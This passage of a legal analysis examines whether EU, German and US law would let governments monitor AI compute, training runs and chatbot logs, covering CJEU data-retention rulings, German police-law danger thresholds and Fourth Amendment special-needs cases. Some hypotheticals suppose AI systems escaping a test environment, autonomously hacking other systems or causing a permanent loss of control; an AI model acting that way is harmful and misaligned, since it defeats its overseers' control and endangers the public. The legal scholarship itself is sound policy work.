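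I expect the definition is most likely to cover AI systems that behave like attackers. A system that breaks into a power company's computers does the same damage as a hostile state's hackers, whether a person or the system itself chose the target. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) lists "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" alongside Russian attacks on EU soil. This is some evidence that EU institutions see such systems as a security threat, but it is limited because the same sentence also lists drought and energy prices.

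### Can a threat be foreseeable without a date or an author?

A government does not have to know when an attack will come or who will carry it out. Authorities rarely know these things about terrorism, and they keep everyone's records because they do not know whose will matter. For AI, the harder requirement to meet is that concrete circumstances must already have arisen.

A government might be able to show that a publicly available model guides untrained people through making a pathogen, that its safeguards have failed, and that someone has been trying to buy the materials. Those circumstances would be concrete even if the police had not identified a suspect. The case is less clear if nobody has tried to buy the materials, but a court might still accept the model's release as enough, because it changed the country's situation. A forecast that models will acquire this ability within a few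 years looks much more like the "general and permanent risk" that the Court rejected.

The same evidence could therefore satisfy the test in *Pfizer*, the antibiotics case, but not the test in the data retention cases, which also depends on the state's present circumstances. Laboratory tests can show that a model can help an attacker, but they usually can't show that a particular country faces a threat from such an attacker.

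Severity helps a threat qualify as a matter of national security, but the government must still show that the threat is genuine. For data retention, the CJEU has not adopted a sliding scale like the one in the German collider order, so a forecast of human extinction needs evidence at least as strong as a forecast of a bombing.

Courts have asked for much less evidence that retaining data works than that a threat exists. Mildebrath and González Vidal (2026), in *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, a briefing for the European Parliament, report that good quantitative evidence is scarce. In a 2020 study for the Commission, law enforcement agencies could not say reliably in how many cases the records had been decisive. A 2026 study of 11 member states found that crime fell, but only at least a year after retention laws took effect, and apparently because people felt watched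 rather than because police made more arrests. The European Court of Human Rights said in 2024 that it had "no doubt" such records could be important, but acknowledged that no empirical data demonstrated it. A government defending compute monitoring could therefore have more trouble proving the threat than showing that monitoring would help.

### France's continuing threat

The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, had referred some of the questions in *La Quadrature* to the CJEU and applied the answers in April 2021. The French government asked it to disregard the judgment as exceeding the EU's powers. The court refused, but found that France faced a serious threat that was both present and foreseeable. It cited six terrorist attacks that killed seven people in 2020 and two more that the authorities foiled in early 2021, as well as espionage, foreign interference and growing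 activity by extremist groups. The court allowed general retention to continue as long as the government regularly reassessed the threat. The government has since renewed it by decree for a year at a time.

The terrorist attacks were clearly concrete circumstances. Espionage and extremism are more doubtful, since almost every large country faces them almost all the time. Rojszczak argues in *National Security and Retention of Telecommunications Data* that the Conseil d'État distorted the idea behind the CJEU's ruling. Kelly (2022) describes the later Irish judgment in *GD judgment and privacy rights* as a "shot across the bow" of the French court. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that the scholar L. M. Landerer accuses France of "creatively exploiting" the exception, because French prosecutors have affirmed a threat continuously since 1994. France's Court of Cassation has nevertheless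 accepted the practice too, and lawyers still disagree about whether it complies with EU law. Berthélémy and Lund (2026) say in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention* that retention for national security has become permanent in practice in Denmark as well.

An AI threat could be even harder to declare over than a terrorist one. A terrorist group may collapse, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it, and developers keep releasing more capable ones. If a government had to show only that such models exist, it could renew its retention order forever. The CJEU allows renewal while a threat persists but also insists that retention remain the exception, and it has not explained what should happen when the threat is permanent.

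The reviewing body could demand fresh evidence at each renewal. The government would have to say which models worried it, whether their safeguards had failed, and why a narrower measure still would not be enough. Irish law has a suitable procedure. Companies have to keep everyone's phone and internet metadata only if the High Court orders it on national security grounds, for at most 12 months. Judges hearing an AI case would need their own technical advisers, because most of the evidence would otherwise come from security agencies and developers.

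France also shows how a security measure can be put to other uses. Its police can apparently obtain data that companies kept for national security by ordering the companies to preserve it for a criminal investigation. The CJEU permits access only for the purpose that justified keeping the data, or for a more important one. Under that rule, a state that collected compute records to prevent a catastrophe could not use them to prosecute ordinary fraud.

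### Does compute monitoring need the national security exception?

Some compute monitoring might be lawful even without a threat to national security. The CJEU does not regard keeping a customer's civil identity data as a serious interference, because a name and address reveal nothing about the customer's communications. A state may therefore require this data to be kept for everyone, without a time limit, even to fight minor crime. In the Irish case, the Court added that a state may require shops to check and record the identity of anyone who buys a prepaid SIM card. A law requiring cloud providers to verify their customers would be quite similar.

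Level 1 goes further than this because it links the customer's name to an amount of compute. The Court treated identity data leniently on the assumption that nobody would link it to information about what the person had done. But the Court judges how serious an interference is by what the data reveals about people's private lives, and the number of chip-hours a company uses reveals very little about them.

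A compute threshold might also count as targeted retention. States may retain data on groups chosen by objective criteria, even if their members are not suspects, to fight serious crime or prevent serious threats to public security. The Court's examples include everyone who uses a phone at an airport or a railway station. A customer who rents thousands of chips belongs to a small group that could train a powerful model, much as a traveler at an airport is in a place that attackers might choose. The Court lets legislatures devise other criteria, provided that those criteria establish at least an indirect link to the danger and do not bring back general retention.

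Belgium's law shows how targeted data retention can become general. According to Berthélémy and Lund, who work for digital rights groups that oppose mass retention, its geographical criteria cover almost the entire country. A threshold of several hundred advanced chips would leave out nearly everyone, but one low enough to catch small teams adapting a model others had trained would include far more customers with no connection to any danger.

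In *Privacy International*, decided the same day as *La Quadrature*, the CJEU held that a state may not make companies send everyone's traffic and location data to its intelligence agencies, even to protect national security. At most, it may require them to keep the data and then request particular records. Levels 1 and 2 both require automatic reports, so a government would have to argue that the threshold makes the reports targeted. It would be safer for providers to keep workload descriptions themselves and release them only in response to a specific request.

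**The exception probably doesn't cover Level 3 at all.** *La Quadrature* allows general retention of traffic and location data, but not of content. In *Schrems* (2015), the CJEU held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to privacy, and that no aim can justify this. If the logs of a running AI model contain people's private messages, routine inspection of those logs could be unlawful for this reason even if the government had proved the threat.

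The Court does allow a milder measure, called a quick freeze. When authorities reasonably suspect a serious crime or an attack on national security, they can order a company to preserve traffic and location data it already holds. A similar power over compute records would stop a cloud provider from deleting evidence while investigators sought permission to read it. Kelly doubts that the Court's suggested alternatives are realistic, and many governments say a freeze often comes too late because companies have already deleted the data. Late orders would be less of a problem with large training runs, which can last for months and leave billing records.

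### Pressure to relax the rules

The CJEU has begun to loosen its approach. *La Quadrature du Net II* (2024) concerned a French agency that warns people who share copyrighted films and music. The Court had previously treated the general retention of IP addresses as a serious interference, but in this case it accepted such retention for ordinary offenses, provided that companies keep the addresses strictly apart from other data so that nobody can draw precise conclusions about a person's private life.

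Advocate General Maciej Szpunar wants to go further. His opinion of September 3, 2026 concerns a Belgian law on records that companies keep to detect fraud and security breaches. According to the CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he would allow the general retention of all traffic and location data if companies kept the categories strictly separate and nobody could combine them. He still found the Belgian law incompatible with EU law because it did not require this separation and let companies decide which data to keep. An advocate general's opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule. Berthélémy and Lund object that keeping the data is an interference even if nobody looks at it. They also point out that Szpunar successfully urged the Court to change its position in the 2024 case.

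If the Court follows the advocate general again, the design of a monitoring system could matter more than the evidence of a threat. He would forbid combining customers' names, chip-hours and types of workload, so a cloud provider might store them in three separate databases. That system would be much less useful for finding dangerous projects. An unknown customer who runs protein simulations on thousands of chips might be suspicious, even though neither an unknown customer nor a protein simulation is suspicious alone. The provider would need to combine the data to spot that customer.

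The Commission may also propose new legislation. It planned to finish an impact assessment in early 2026 and suggested a proposal could follow by mid-year. *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026) reported in July that the assessment was still unpublished and that the proposal had become less certain because at least one influential member state had reservations. The discussion concerns phone, internet and messaging companies, not firms that rent out chips.

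Its outcome could still affect compute monitoring, because many governments want to exclude national security from EU data retention law. All 15 that answered a 2025 survey supported this and considered targeted retention insufficient. If they succeeded, the CJEU would have fewer opportunities to examine whether a threat was genuine. The European Court of Human Rights could still review national security measures, and the CJEU might find other grounds to do so, such as a cloud provider's freedom to offer its services across the EU.

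## When may German authorities carry out surveillance before a danger is concrete?

Under EU law, data retention depends on whether a country as a whole faces a serious threat. Under German constitutional law, surveillance also depends on what the authorities already know about the particular case. In two decades of rulings, mostly about terrorism, the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) has let surveillance begin somewhat earlier than traditional police law did. But the court still requires specific facts for serious intrusions, and a general fear of AI does not meet that requirement, however terrible the feared outcome. A government might avoid the problem by regulating developers and cloud providers as businesses, much as it regulates banks.

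### From a general threat to a concrete danger

In German police law, a concrete danger (*konkrete Gefahr*) exists when events in a particular case are sufficiently likely to cause harm in the foreseeable future unless somebody intervenes. Nobody has to intend the harm, so a leaking gas tank can count as well as a bomb plot. Newspapers sometimes describe the standard more strictly. Rath (2026), for example, writes in *Ausweitung der Polizeibefugnisse* that the harm must be about to occur, which is closer to what the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) calls a present danger.

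| Threshold | What the authorities must show | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Present danger (*gegenwärtige Gefahr*) | Harm has begun, or is almost certain to begin very soon | An AI system is shutting down a hospital's computers |
| Concrete danger (*konkrete Gefahr*) | Harm is sufficiently likely in this case in the foreseeable future | A group has a working model for attacking hospitals and is probing one hospital's network |
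| Danger taking concrete shape (*konkretisierte Gefahr*) | Specific facts point to a type of event and to particular people, but the course of events is still unclear | A known group is training a model on stolen hospital passwords |
| Bavaria's impending danger (*drohende Gefahr*) | A person's conduct or preparations suggest a serious attack in the foreseeable future | The same group, but the police may step in as well as investigate |
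| General threat situation | Harm is possible, but no facts point to a particular case | Experts warn that large models could help attackers |

The BVerfG used the words "impending danger" to describe a danger taking concrete shape, and Bavaria copied much of the court's wording. The Bavarian clause is controversial largely because it lets the police do more than gather information.

### The search for sleepers

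After the attacks of September 11, 2001, investigators learned that some of the hijackers had lived in Germany as students. The police feared that other "sleepers" were living there inconspicuously, awaiting orders, and decided to search for them by computer. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006* (2006), a Düsseldorf court ordered universities, local registration offices and the national register of foreigners to hand over data on men born between October 1960 and October 1983.

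In North Rhine-Westphalia alone, the police received about 5.2 million records. They filtered these for Muslims aged 18 to 40 who were current or former students and were born in, or citizens of, certain countries. This left 11,004 records, or about one in 475. The German states together sent almost 32,000 records to the Federal Criminal Police Office, which compared them with other lists, such as holders of pilot licenses. More than four years later, the search had not identified any sleepers.

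A Moroccan student in Duisburg challenged the search and won. The BVerfG upheld the state's police law, which required a present danger, but held by six votes to two that the lower courts had misapplied it. Because an attack could kill so many people, those courts had treated the mere possibility of one as a present danger. The BVerfG said the constitution did not require a present danger, since such a search takes time and would usually come too late if police had to wait for one. But the court held that the constitution required at least a concrete danger, and that neither the continuing threat of terrorism after September 11 nor political tension abroad was enough.

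How the search worked mattered more to the decision than its lack of results, because a method can be suitable even if it rarely produces useful information. The search covered an enormous number of people who had done nothing to attract attention, combined data from different sources, and used religion as a criterion. It could stigmatize Muslims and expose them to further investigation. Because sleepers behave like everybody else, the police had no suspicious conduct to look for.

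The Federal Constitutional Court accepted that the required probability falls as the severity of the possible harm rises, as in the later collider order. A lighter intrusion also lowers the required probability and allows weaker supporting facts. But a sufficient probability is always necessary, and a serious intrusion always requires specific facts. The lower courts had considered only the size of the possible harm, not the weight of the intrusion or the search's chances of success. The state's duty to protect life, which also appears in the Kalkar and collider cases, did not remove these limits, because the state may fulfill that duty only by constitutional means.

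Justice Haas dissented, arguing that the greater the possible damage, the less probability the police should need. She considered the intrusion minor because the state already had the data, a computer compared it in seconds, and the police had individually checked fewer than a hundred people in the case. In such a large collection, she argued, everyone else was effectively anonymous.

Her argument is probably stronger for records of chip-hours, which do not reveal anyone's religion and would cover far fewer people. The majority answered that harmless data can become revealing when officials link it with other data. That concern applies more to level 2 than to level 1.

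### How early surveillance can begin

In the next major case, in February 2008, the BVerfG struck down a power that let North Rhine-Westphalia's domestic intelligence agency secretly enter people's computers. It also recognized a right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems. The state may search a computer remotely only if facts, not just presumptions or general experience, indicate a danger to an exceptionally important interest, such as life or the existence of the state. It normally also needs a judge's approval. In the translation published by GUARDINT, a research project on the oversight of surveillance, a concrete danger depends on three criteria: an individual case, a risk close to becoming actual harm, and particular people who would cause that harm.

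The Federal Constitutional Court nevertheless allowed a remote search before harm was sufficiently likely to occur soon, as long as specific facts pointed to a danger from particular people. In the same judgment, it struck down a power to read protected online messages because the agency could use it on a purely precautionary basis. It upheld a power to obtain bank account and transaction data in certain investigations. Bank data resembles compute records more closely than private messages do, since it mostly shows who paid whom, how much and when. But the agency needed factual indications of a serious danger in the individual case, so the ruling is not a precedent for automatic reports on every large customer.

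The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 20 April 2016* (2016) set a general test for surveillance before a danger is concrete. It concerned the Federal Criminal Police Office's wide powers to prevent international terrorism, including phone tapping, remote searches and listening devices in homes. The court approved these powers in principle but found many of the detailed rules unconstitutional.

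Under the 2016 test, covert surveillance may begin before anyone can foresee exactly how the harm will come about. Specific facts must indicate a danger to an exceptionally significant interest, and two conditions apply:

- The authorities can tell at least what type of event might occur, and that it will occur within a foreseeable time.
- They know enough about the people involved to aim the surveillance at them and largely confine it to them.

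The court relaxed the first condition for terrorism, because terrorists often plan far ahead, may act alone without a criminal record, and can strike almost anywhere. The authorities do not need to know the type or timing of an attack if a person's own conduct makes it specifically probable that they will commit a terrorist act in the not too distant future. The judges gave the example of someone who enters Germany after attending a terrorist training camp.

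This exception has limited use against AI catastrophes. The police can use it against an extremist whose plans are unclear, but only if they already know who the extremist is. It also does not fit a careless laboratory. The 2016 judgment describes terrorism as crime that aims to destabilize society by attacking random people, and a developer who accidentally loses control of a system has no such aim.

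Under the 2016 judgment, the state may never target the "core of private life", however large the threat or strong the public interest. This core includes a person's feelings, reflections and most intimate conversations. If a surveillance power is likely to capture such material, the law must include safeguards, often an independent body that removes the material before investigators see it. People confide in AI chatbots about their health, marriages and fears, so a level 3 inspection of chatbot logs would probably need such safeguards. The protection doesn't cover conversations about planning a crime.

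### Intelligence, data analysis and stored records

In April 2022, the BVerfG ruled on the law governing Bavaria's domestic intelligence agency. It held that such agencies may generally start surveillance before a danger is concrete, because they only observe and have no police powers. They need sufficient factual indications that a group or activity threatens the constitutional order or another interest they protect, and that surveillance is necessary in the particular case. For the most intrusive methods, such as remote searches, the thresholds are as strict as those for the police.

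In exchange for this freedom, the agency may pass information from covert surveillance to the police only to protect a particularly important interest, and usually only once a danger has at least begun to take concrete shape. The court found several parts of the Bavarian law unconstitutional, including rules on data sharing, undercover agents and tracking mobile phones.

If an extremist group were trying to acquire dangerous AI, an intelligence agency could therefore start watching it earlier than the police could. The agency would have no similar basis for watching an ordinary company just because the company trained large models.

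In February 2023, the BVerfG considered software that searches and combines police databases. Hesse was using a Palantir system under a state law, and Hamburg had passed a similar law. The court held that the threshold for using such software depends on how much data it can use and what it can do with the data. If it can produce detailed profiles or generate new suspicions, the police may use it only when a danger is at least taking concrete shape. A legislature that wants a lower threshold must restrict the data and the methods. The court struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own.

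Bäuerle (2026) reports in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* that federal and state legislatures have since responded with various rules, two of which already face constitutional complaints. The 2023 ruling would matter for compute monitoring if an agency combined chip-hour reports with records of travel, payments and laboratory purchases to find a planned attack. That analysis would be much more intrusive than the original reports, so it would need its own justification.

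The latest major ruling again concerned the Federal Criminal Police Office, whose computer systems the legislature had reorganized. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 1 October 2024* (2024), one reason for the reform was that investigators had lost time linking incompatible systems when they investigated the National Socialist Underground, a neo-Nazi group whose murders came to light in 2011.

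The judges objected to two parts of the law. One allowed covert surveillance of a suspect's contacts even when the conditions for watching the suspect might not be met. The other let the police store data about people accused of crimes for possible future use, without requiring a sufficient forecast that each person would be connected with a future crime. The same reasoning would make it hard for the police to keep a permanent file on everyone who had ever rented many chips, most of whom have never been accused of anything.

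### Bavaria's impending danger

Bavaria adopted its clause in July 2017 and presented it as implementing the 2016 judgment. The clause allowed the police to take "necessary measures" to investigate an impending danger and stop it from developing. The opposition Greens objected that the term was far too vague for police or judges to apply. In 2018, the state parliament added impending danger to many special police powers, including powers over mail and telecommunications. An application for judicial review published by Die Linke (2018), a left-wing party, argued that the law went well beyond the exceptional cases in which the BVerfG had accepted an earlier threshold.

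The legislature revised the clause in 2021 after an expert commission reviewed it. The new version, Article 11a, no longer covers threats to valuable property. It protects the state, life, health, freedom, sexual self-determination, critical infrastructure and important cultural property.

Bavaria's own constitutional court upheld Article 11a on March 13, 2025, but only after narrowing it. The Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof's *Generalklausel des Art. 11 a Polizeiaufgabengesetz* (2025) lists three limits:

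- When the police rely on a person's conduct alone, they must expect a terrorist attack or something comparable.
- They may use Article 11a for the most severe intrusions only temporarily, when a new kind of threat arises that the legislature has not yet considered.
- They may not use it to intrude deeply on a person's control over personal data.

The court also held that Article 11a does not authorize covert measures or action against uninvolved third parties. But it accepted that a legislature may in principle use the lower threshold for any preventive police power, not just for surveillance of terrorists.

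The exception in the second limit is temporary, and a government that considered AI a new kind of threat would find it hard to invoke once the legislature had debated the danger and decided what to do. The third limit would in any case rule out reading a customer's private data. Article 11a also refers to "attacks", so it probably does not cover an accidental loss of control. VerfGH München's *Verfassungsmäßigkeit der Eingriffsbefugnis in Art. 11a PAG* (2025) recounts that the state parliament replaced "acts of violence" in the original bill with the broader word "attacks" before passing the clause. Hacking by an AI system that somebody had directed would fit the new wording more easily than the original.

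The March 2025 decision left Bavaria's special police powers for separate proceedings. It also applied the Bavarian constitution, so the BVerfG still has to decide whether the law complies with the national constitution. In *Stellungnahme*, a submission for people challenging the law, the law professor Hong (2024) explained that their complaint also covers the current version, which he described as largely unchanged.

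The BVerfG's First Senate scheduled two days of argument, according to the Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Bayerisches Polizeigesetz in Karlsruhe auf Prüfstand* (2026), and the hearing opened on July 7, 2026. Abendzeitung's *Bundesverfassungsgericht prüft Bayerns Polizeigesetz* (2026) reports that impending danger was one of the main subjects, along with preventive detention and police use of hand grenades. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. It could confirm that the police may intervene as well as carry out surveillance when a danger is only taking shape, or it could limit the lower threshold to surveillance.

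### A tip about one developer

Suppose an informant tells the police that a named developer in Munich is training a model to attack hospitals. If the informant gives no details, the tip may be only an assumption. The police can look at the developer's public websites, which generally does not interfere with a fundamental right, and question the informant further.

The police then learn that the developer has rented 5,000 chips, collected stolen hospital passwords, and told two associates that the model will be ready in March. They now know the type of event, roughly when it might happen, and who is involved. This would probably satisfy both conditions of the 2016 test, and a judge could authorize the police to intercept the developer's messages.

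They could probably search the rented servers too, although these belong to a cloud provider. The 2016 judgment allows a remote search of somebody else's system if facts suggest that the target keeps relevant information there and that searching the target's own system would not be enough. They would have to avoid other customers' data as far as possible.

Suppose the developer is careless instead of hostile. A former employee reports that the model has twice escaped from its test environment, and that the company plans to connect it to the internet next month. The terrorism exception does not apply, but ordinary police law covers accidents as well as attacks. The police would have to show that serious harm was sufficiently likely in this case. Because the possible harm is so large, they could meet this test with a lower probability, and they could cite the two escapes as specific facts.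 But a court might doubt that an escape from a test environment is good evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

### A worry about every large training run

A government that wanted its police to inspect all large training runs because one might someday cause a disaster would be in a much weaker position. It could not say what kind of event to expect, when it would happen or who would be involved. Expert warnings and forecasts of future capabilities resemble the general threat that the BVerfG rejected as a justification in 2006, and the inspections would again be meant to create suspicion where none existed. A survey in which most experts put the risk of extinction at 10 percent might satisfy a demand for probability, but it would not change this because it would contain no facts about any particular training run.

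The government might argue instead that AI poses a permanent danger (*Dauergefahr*), meaning that harm could occur at any time over a long period. The Federal Constitutional Court has accepted this category and mentioned terrorist sleepers as a possible example. But a permanent danger, like any other concrete danger, requires specific facts that show a sufficient probability of harm.

The 2006 order does permit a broad search in some cases. Suppose somebody has stolen a model that can guide the production of a pathogen, and the police have intercepted a message showing that the thief is running it on rented chips in Germany to prepare an attack. They do not know who the thief is or which provider rented out the chips. They could show a concrete danger, and searching every provider's customer records might be proportionate because it would help them find the thief. The search would include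 the records of thousands of innocent customers, but it would end once the danger had passed.

### Would regulating businesses avoid the thresholds?

Many German officials inspect businesses without suspecting anyone. Food inspectors visit restaurants, and the financial regulator can demand information from any bank. The BVerfG accepts this. In a 1971 case about a dry-cleaning business, it held that officials may enter business premises during normal hours under less strict conditions than apply to searching a home, as long as a statute clearly defines the inspection's purpose and scope.

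The court's December 2018 ruling on automatic license-plate readers is closer to the present question. The court said that checks without specific grounds can be justified if they relate to a risky activity or a special source of danger, and gave environmental and business regulation as examples. The 2016 judgment also gives legislatures more room when a preventive measure is less intrusive.

A legislature could therefore probably require level 1 reports from cloud providers, and perhaps level 2 reports from developers about their own work, without showing a concrete danger. It would rely on facts about an activity rather than a person, which is easier but still requires some evidence. The government would have to persuade the court that large training runs are a special source of danger, while nobody disputes that cars and restaurant kitchens can hurt people. The court usually gives legislatures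 some latitude to forecast under uncertainty, especially if they impose only a light burden and agree to review the results.

Calling a measure business regulation would not exempt it from the police thresholds if its real effect were to put people under surveillance. In the sleepers case, the BVerfG judged the order to universities and public offices by its effect on the students. An inspector who read chatbot logs would likewise intrude on the users, who have not chosen to enter a regulated business. A developer may have to accept inspections of its safety tests and security, but it can't waive its users' privacy on their behalf. Level 3 would therefore be exempt from the police thresholds only where inspectors could examine a company's own code or technical records without seeing other people's private data.

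The thresholds could also apply when a regulator shares its information. In 2020, the BVerfG held that police generally need a concrete danger even to obtain a phone customer's name and address, though a danger taking concrete shape is enough if the interest at stake is sufficiently important. Under the 2016 judgment, an authority that wants to use surveillance data for a new purpose must usually show that the purpose would justify collecting the data again by similarly intrusive means, and that the data provides a specific basis for further investigation. A regulator that noticed signs of a planned attack in one customer's reports could probably alert the police, but it could not simply give them the whole register to search.

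## Must the US government show a hazard before searching without suspicion?

The government usually must show a hazard, but courts have accepted fairly indirect evidence when the feared harm was a terrorist attack. The default rule under the Fourth Amendment, much as in German police law, is that officials need facts about a particular person or place before they search. The exceptions cover airports, railways, ferries and a few dangerous trades. A law allowing inspections of AI workloads without suspicion would have to fit one of these exceptions.

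### The special-needs exception

A judge may issue a search warrant only on probable cause, meaning a fair probability that evidence will turn up in the place searched. A detailed tip about one developer might justify a warrant for that developer's rented servers, but not for every large customer's.

Courts relax this rule when a search serves "special needs" beyond ordinary crime control. They weigh the government's interest against the loss of privacy and ask whether requiring a warrant or individual suspicion would be impractical. The usual example is a hidden hazard, such as bad wiring inside a wall, which gives no one a reason to suspect the homeowner. Since 1967, housing inspectors have therefore been able to get warrants for a whole area based on the age and condition of its buildings.

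### Railway crews, customs officers and candidates

The government had its best evidence in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld blood and urine tests for railway crews after serious accidents. Over eight years, employees impaired by alcohol or drugs had caused 45 accidents and incidents, which killed 34 people and injured 66. One study had classified 23 percent of operating staff as problem drinkers.

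The U.S. Supreme Court decided *National Treasury Employees Union v. Von Raab* (1989) on the same day, by five votes to four, with almost no such record. The Customs Service was testing employees for drugs if they wanted jobs that involved intercepting drugs or carrying a gun. Its commissioner believed the service was "largely drug-free", and no more than 5 of 3,600 employees had tested positive.

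Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, found the tests reasonable anyway. He reasoned that an officer who used drugs might take bribes, let shipments through or shoot badly. Drug use was also so common in the United States that no workplace was likely to be free of it, and the government could act to keep the problem from reaching sensitive jobs.

Kennedy compared the tests with airport screening. In 15 years, screeners had checked more than 9.5 billion people and found 42,000 firearms, about one for every 226,000 people. He thought a low yield could indicate successful deterrence. That may be true of airports, where screening began after a wave of hijackings, but searches would also find little if there had never been a problem. A government defending compute monitoring after ten years without a catastrophe would face the same ambiguity.

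He also quoted Judge Henry Friendly, who wrote in 1974 that when a hijacker could kill hundreds of people, "that danger alone meets the test of reasonableness". The reasoning resembles Learned Hand's formula in *Dennis*, but Friendly also required that officials search in good faith to prevent hijackings, that the search have a reasonable scope, and that passengers know about it in advance so that they can choose not to fly.

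The majority approved only part of the program. The Customs Service also tested people who would handle classified material, and its list included baggage clerks, messengers and animal caretakers. The justices sent that part back to the lower court because the category looked broader than its purpose required. A compute threshold that covered many film studios and weather forecasters would be open to the same objection.

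Justice Scalia joined the railway decision because of the accident record, but he dissented in the customs case, noting that the government could not name a single instance in which drug use had led a customs officer to take a bribe or miss a shot. He accepted, however, that a general assumption might be enough in a workplace where an error could be so catastrophic "that no risk whatever is tolerable", such as the secured areas of a nuclear power plant. This is the most useful sentence in either case for a government worried about AI, since it comes from the justice who wanted more evidence, but his example was a nuclear plant, which nobody doubted could cause a disaster.

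In *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that Georgia could not require candidates for state office to pass a drug test. Georgia had no evidence that its officials used drugs, but the Customs Service had hardly any about its own employees when the Court upheld its drug tests. Justice Ginsburg distinguished the two cases by the danger of drug use and the alternatives to testing. Customs officers handled drugs, met smugglers who could bribe them, and did work that supervisors could not watch every day. Candidates are under constant public scrutiny and seldom do jobs in which a moment's impairment could kill someone.

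Ginsburg wrote that Georgia had shown no "concrete hazard" and mainly wanted to display its commitment to fighting drugs. She added that a documented drug problem would strengthen the case for testing but was not always necessary. Where the risk to public safety is "substantial and real", as at airports, officials may search everyone.

### Roadblocks, subways and ferries

An effective search can still be unconstitutional because of its purpose. In 1998 the Indianapolis police set up roadblocks to look for drugs, stopped 1,161 vehicles and made 55 drug arrests, a much higher yield than the customs tests. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000) because the roadblocks mainly served ordinary crime control. The justices said the police could almost certainly use a suitable roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack. The Congressional Research Service's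 *Governmental Drug Testing Programs* applies the same principle to drug tests, which are probably unconstitutional without suspicion if they mainly serve criminal law enforcement.

A monitoring law would therefore be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge if the reports went to a safety agency and prosecutors could not use them routinely. The Customs Service could not give its test results to prosecutors without the employee's consent. For AI, prevention and prosecution are harder to separate, because anyone who uses a model to build a biological weapon is already committing a crime.

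Two federal appeals rulings from 2006 come closest to the AI problem, because both concerned attacks that were rare, potentially catastrophic and impossible to predict. One arose from New York, where police began checking bags at some subway entrances in July 2005, after bombers struck London's transport system. They picked riders by a fixed count, looked only for explosives, and let anyone who refused a search leave the station. Riders sued, arguing that the city knew of no specific threat and that a bomber could walk to another entrance.

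In *MacWade v. Kelly*, the court upheld random searches on the New York subway. It found the risk of a terrorist attack substantial and real, citing foiled plots against the subway and recent bombings in Madrid, Moscow and London. Security experts had testified that terrorists prefer predictable targets and that random checks would make attacks harder to plan. The judges accepted this testimony and declined to decide how many checkpoints the city needed.

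*Cassidy v. Chertoff* went further by allowing searches without evidence of a threat to the particular ferries involved. Two commuters had objected when a Lake Champlain ferry company began searching some passengers' bags and car trunks under a federal security law. They doubted that terrorists had much interest in the lake. The court deferred to the Coast Guard's judgment that large passenger vessels were at high risk.

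| Search | Evidence from that setting | Evidence from elsewhere | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway crews | 45 accidents and incidents in eight years | Not needed | Upheld |
| Customs officers | 5 positive tests in 3,600, no harm traced to drugs | Drug use in other workplaces | Upheld |
| Georgia candidates | None | No danger to public safety shown | Struck down |
| Subway riders | Foiled plots | Bombings in three foreign cities | Upheld |
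| Ferry passengers | None | Attacks on other transport, Coast Guard assessment | Upheld |

One rule fits all five results. The government must show a realistic way for serious harm to occur at the place searched, based on experience in that setting or similar ones, but it does not need to show a threat against that particular place. The main purpose of the search must be to prevent the harm, and the search must be limited in proportion. No court asked for a probability, or for anything as demanding as the finding of significant risk in the Benzene case.

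The cases conflict over how well a search has to work. In 1979 the Supreme Court banned random stops to check drivers' licenses, partly because the police would have to stop so many people to find one unlicensed driver. Ten years later it accepted drug testing that had found one positive in 720 tests, and the subway ruling required no figures. The cases also conflict somewhat over timing. The justices in *Edmond* mentioned an imminent attack, while New York's bag searches had no end date. The subway and ferry rulings bind federal courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, so judges elsewhere could be stricter.

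An AI catastrophe would be at least as severe as a subway bombing, but the government cannot cite a past example, as it could with the bombings in Madrid and London. It comes closest with cyberattacks, because AI agents have already broken into companies' computers. For a pathogen made with an AI system's help, it could cite past biological attacks but would need evidence that AI makes them easier. For a permanent loss of control, it could not cite a comparable disaster anywhere. A judge might accept Scalia's remark about nuclear plants in place of a past example, or might decide that he made it only because the hazard was undisputed.

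The scope of the search would matter just as much. A bag check takes seconds and ends when the officer sees no bomb. An inspector looking for dangerous capabilities in training data or code might have to read much of it, and would learn the company's secrets even if nothing was wrong.

### Could AI be a closely regulated industry?

A separate exception covers businesses whose owners have long had to expect inspectors. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police checked a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant, under a state law on dismantling vehicles, and found stolen cars. The Supreme Court upheld the inspection and set three conditions for closely regulated industries:

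- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Inspections without a warrant are necessary to make the regulation work.
- The statute does the job of a warrant, by telling owners that inspectors will come and limiting when, where and what they may inspect.

Lower courts applied *Burger* to many other trades until the Supreme Court narrowed it in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). The city required hotels to record their guests' names, addresses and vehicles, and to show the register to any police officer who asked. A hotel owner who refused could go to jail for six months. The justices held, five to four, that the owner must first have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker, such as an administrative judge, to review the demand. They did not question the duty to keep the register.

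Sotomayor wrote for the majority that the Supreme Court had recognized only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. Running a hotel did not pose a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Many businesses, like hotels, need licenses and must meet sanitary standards, and an exception that covered all of them would defeat the rule.

Cloud computing looks much more like hotels than mines. Providers rent general-purpose space to all kinds of customers, most of them harmless, and have no long history of government inspection. Frontier AI development has a better chance of qualifying for this exception, because it is a narrow activity and the suspected danger comes from the product itself. Its novelty would not rule it out. In *Donovan v. Dewey*, a 1981 case about mines, the Supreme Court observed that a strict test of age would exempt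 new industries with enormous potential hazards, such as nuclear power. The government would still have to establish the hazard, so the exception does not remove the need for evidence. The same question arises for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, where the danger of the material is not in dispute.

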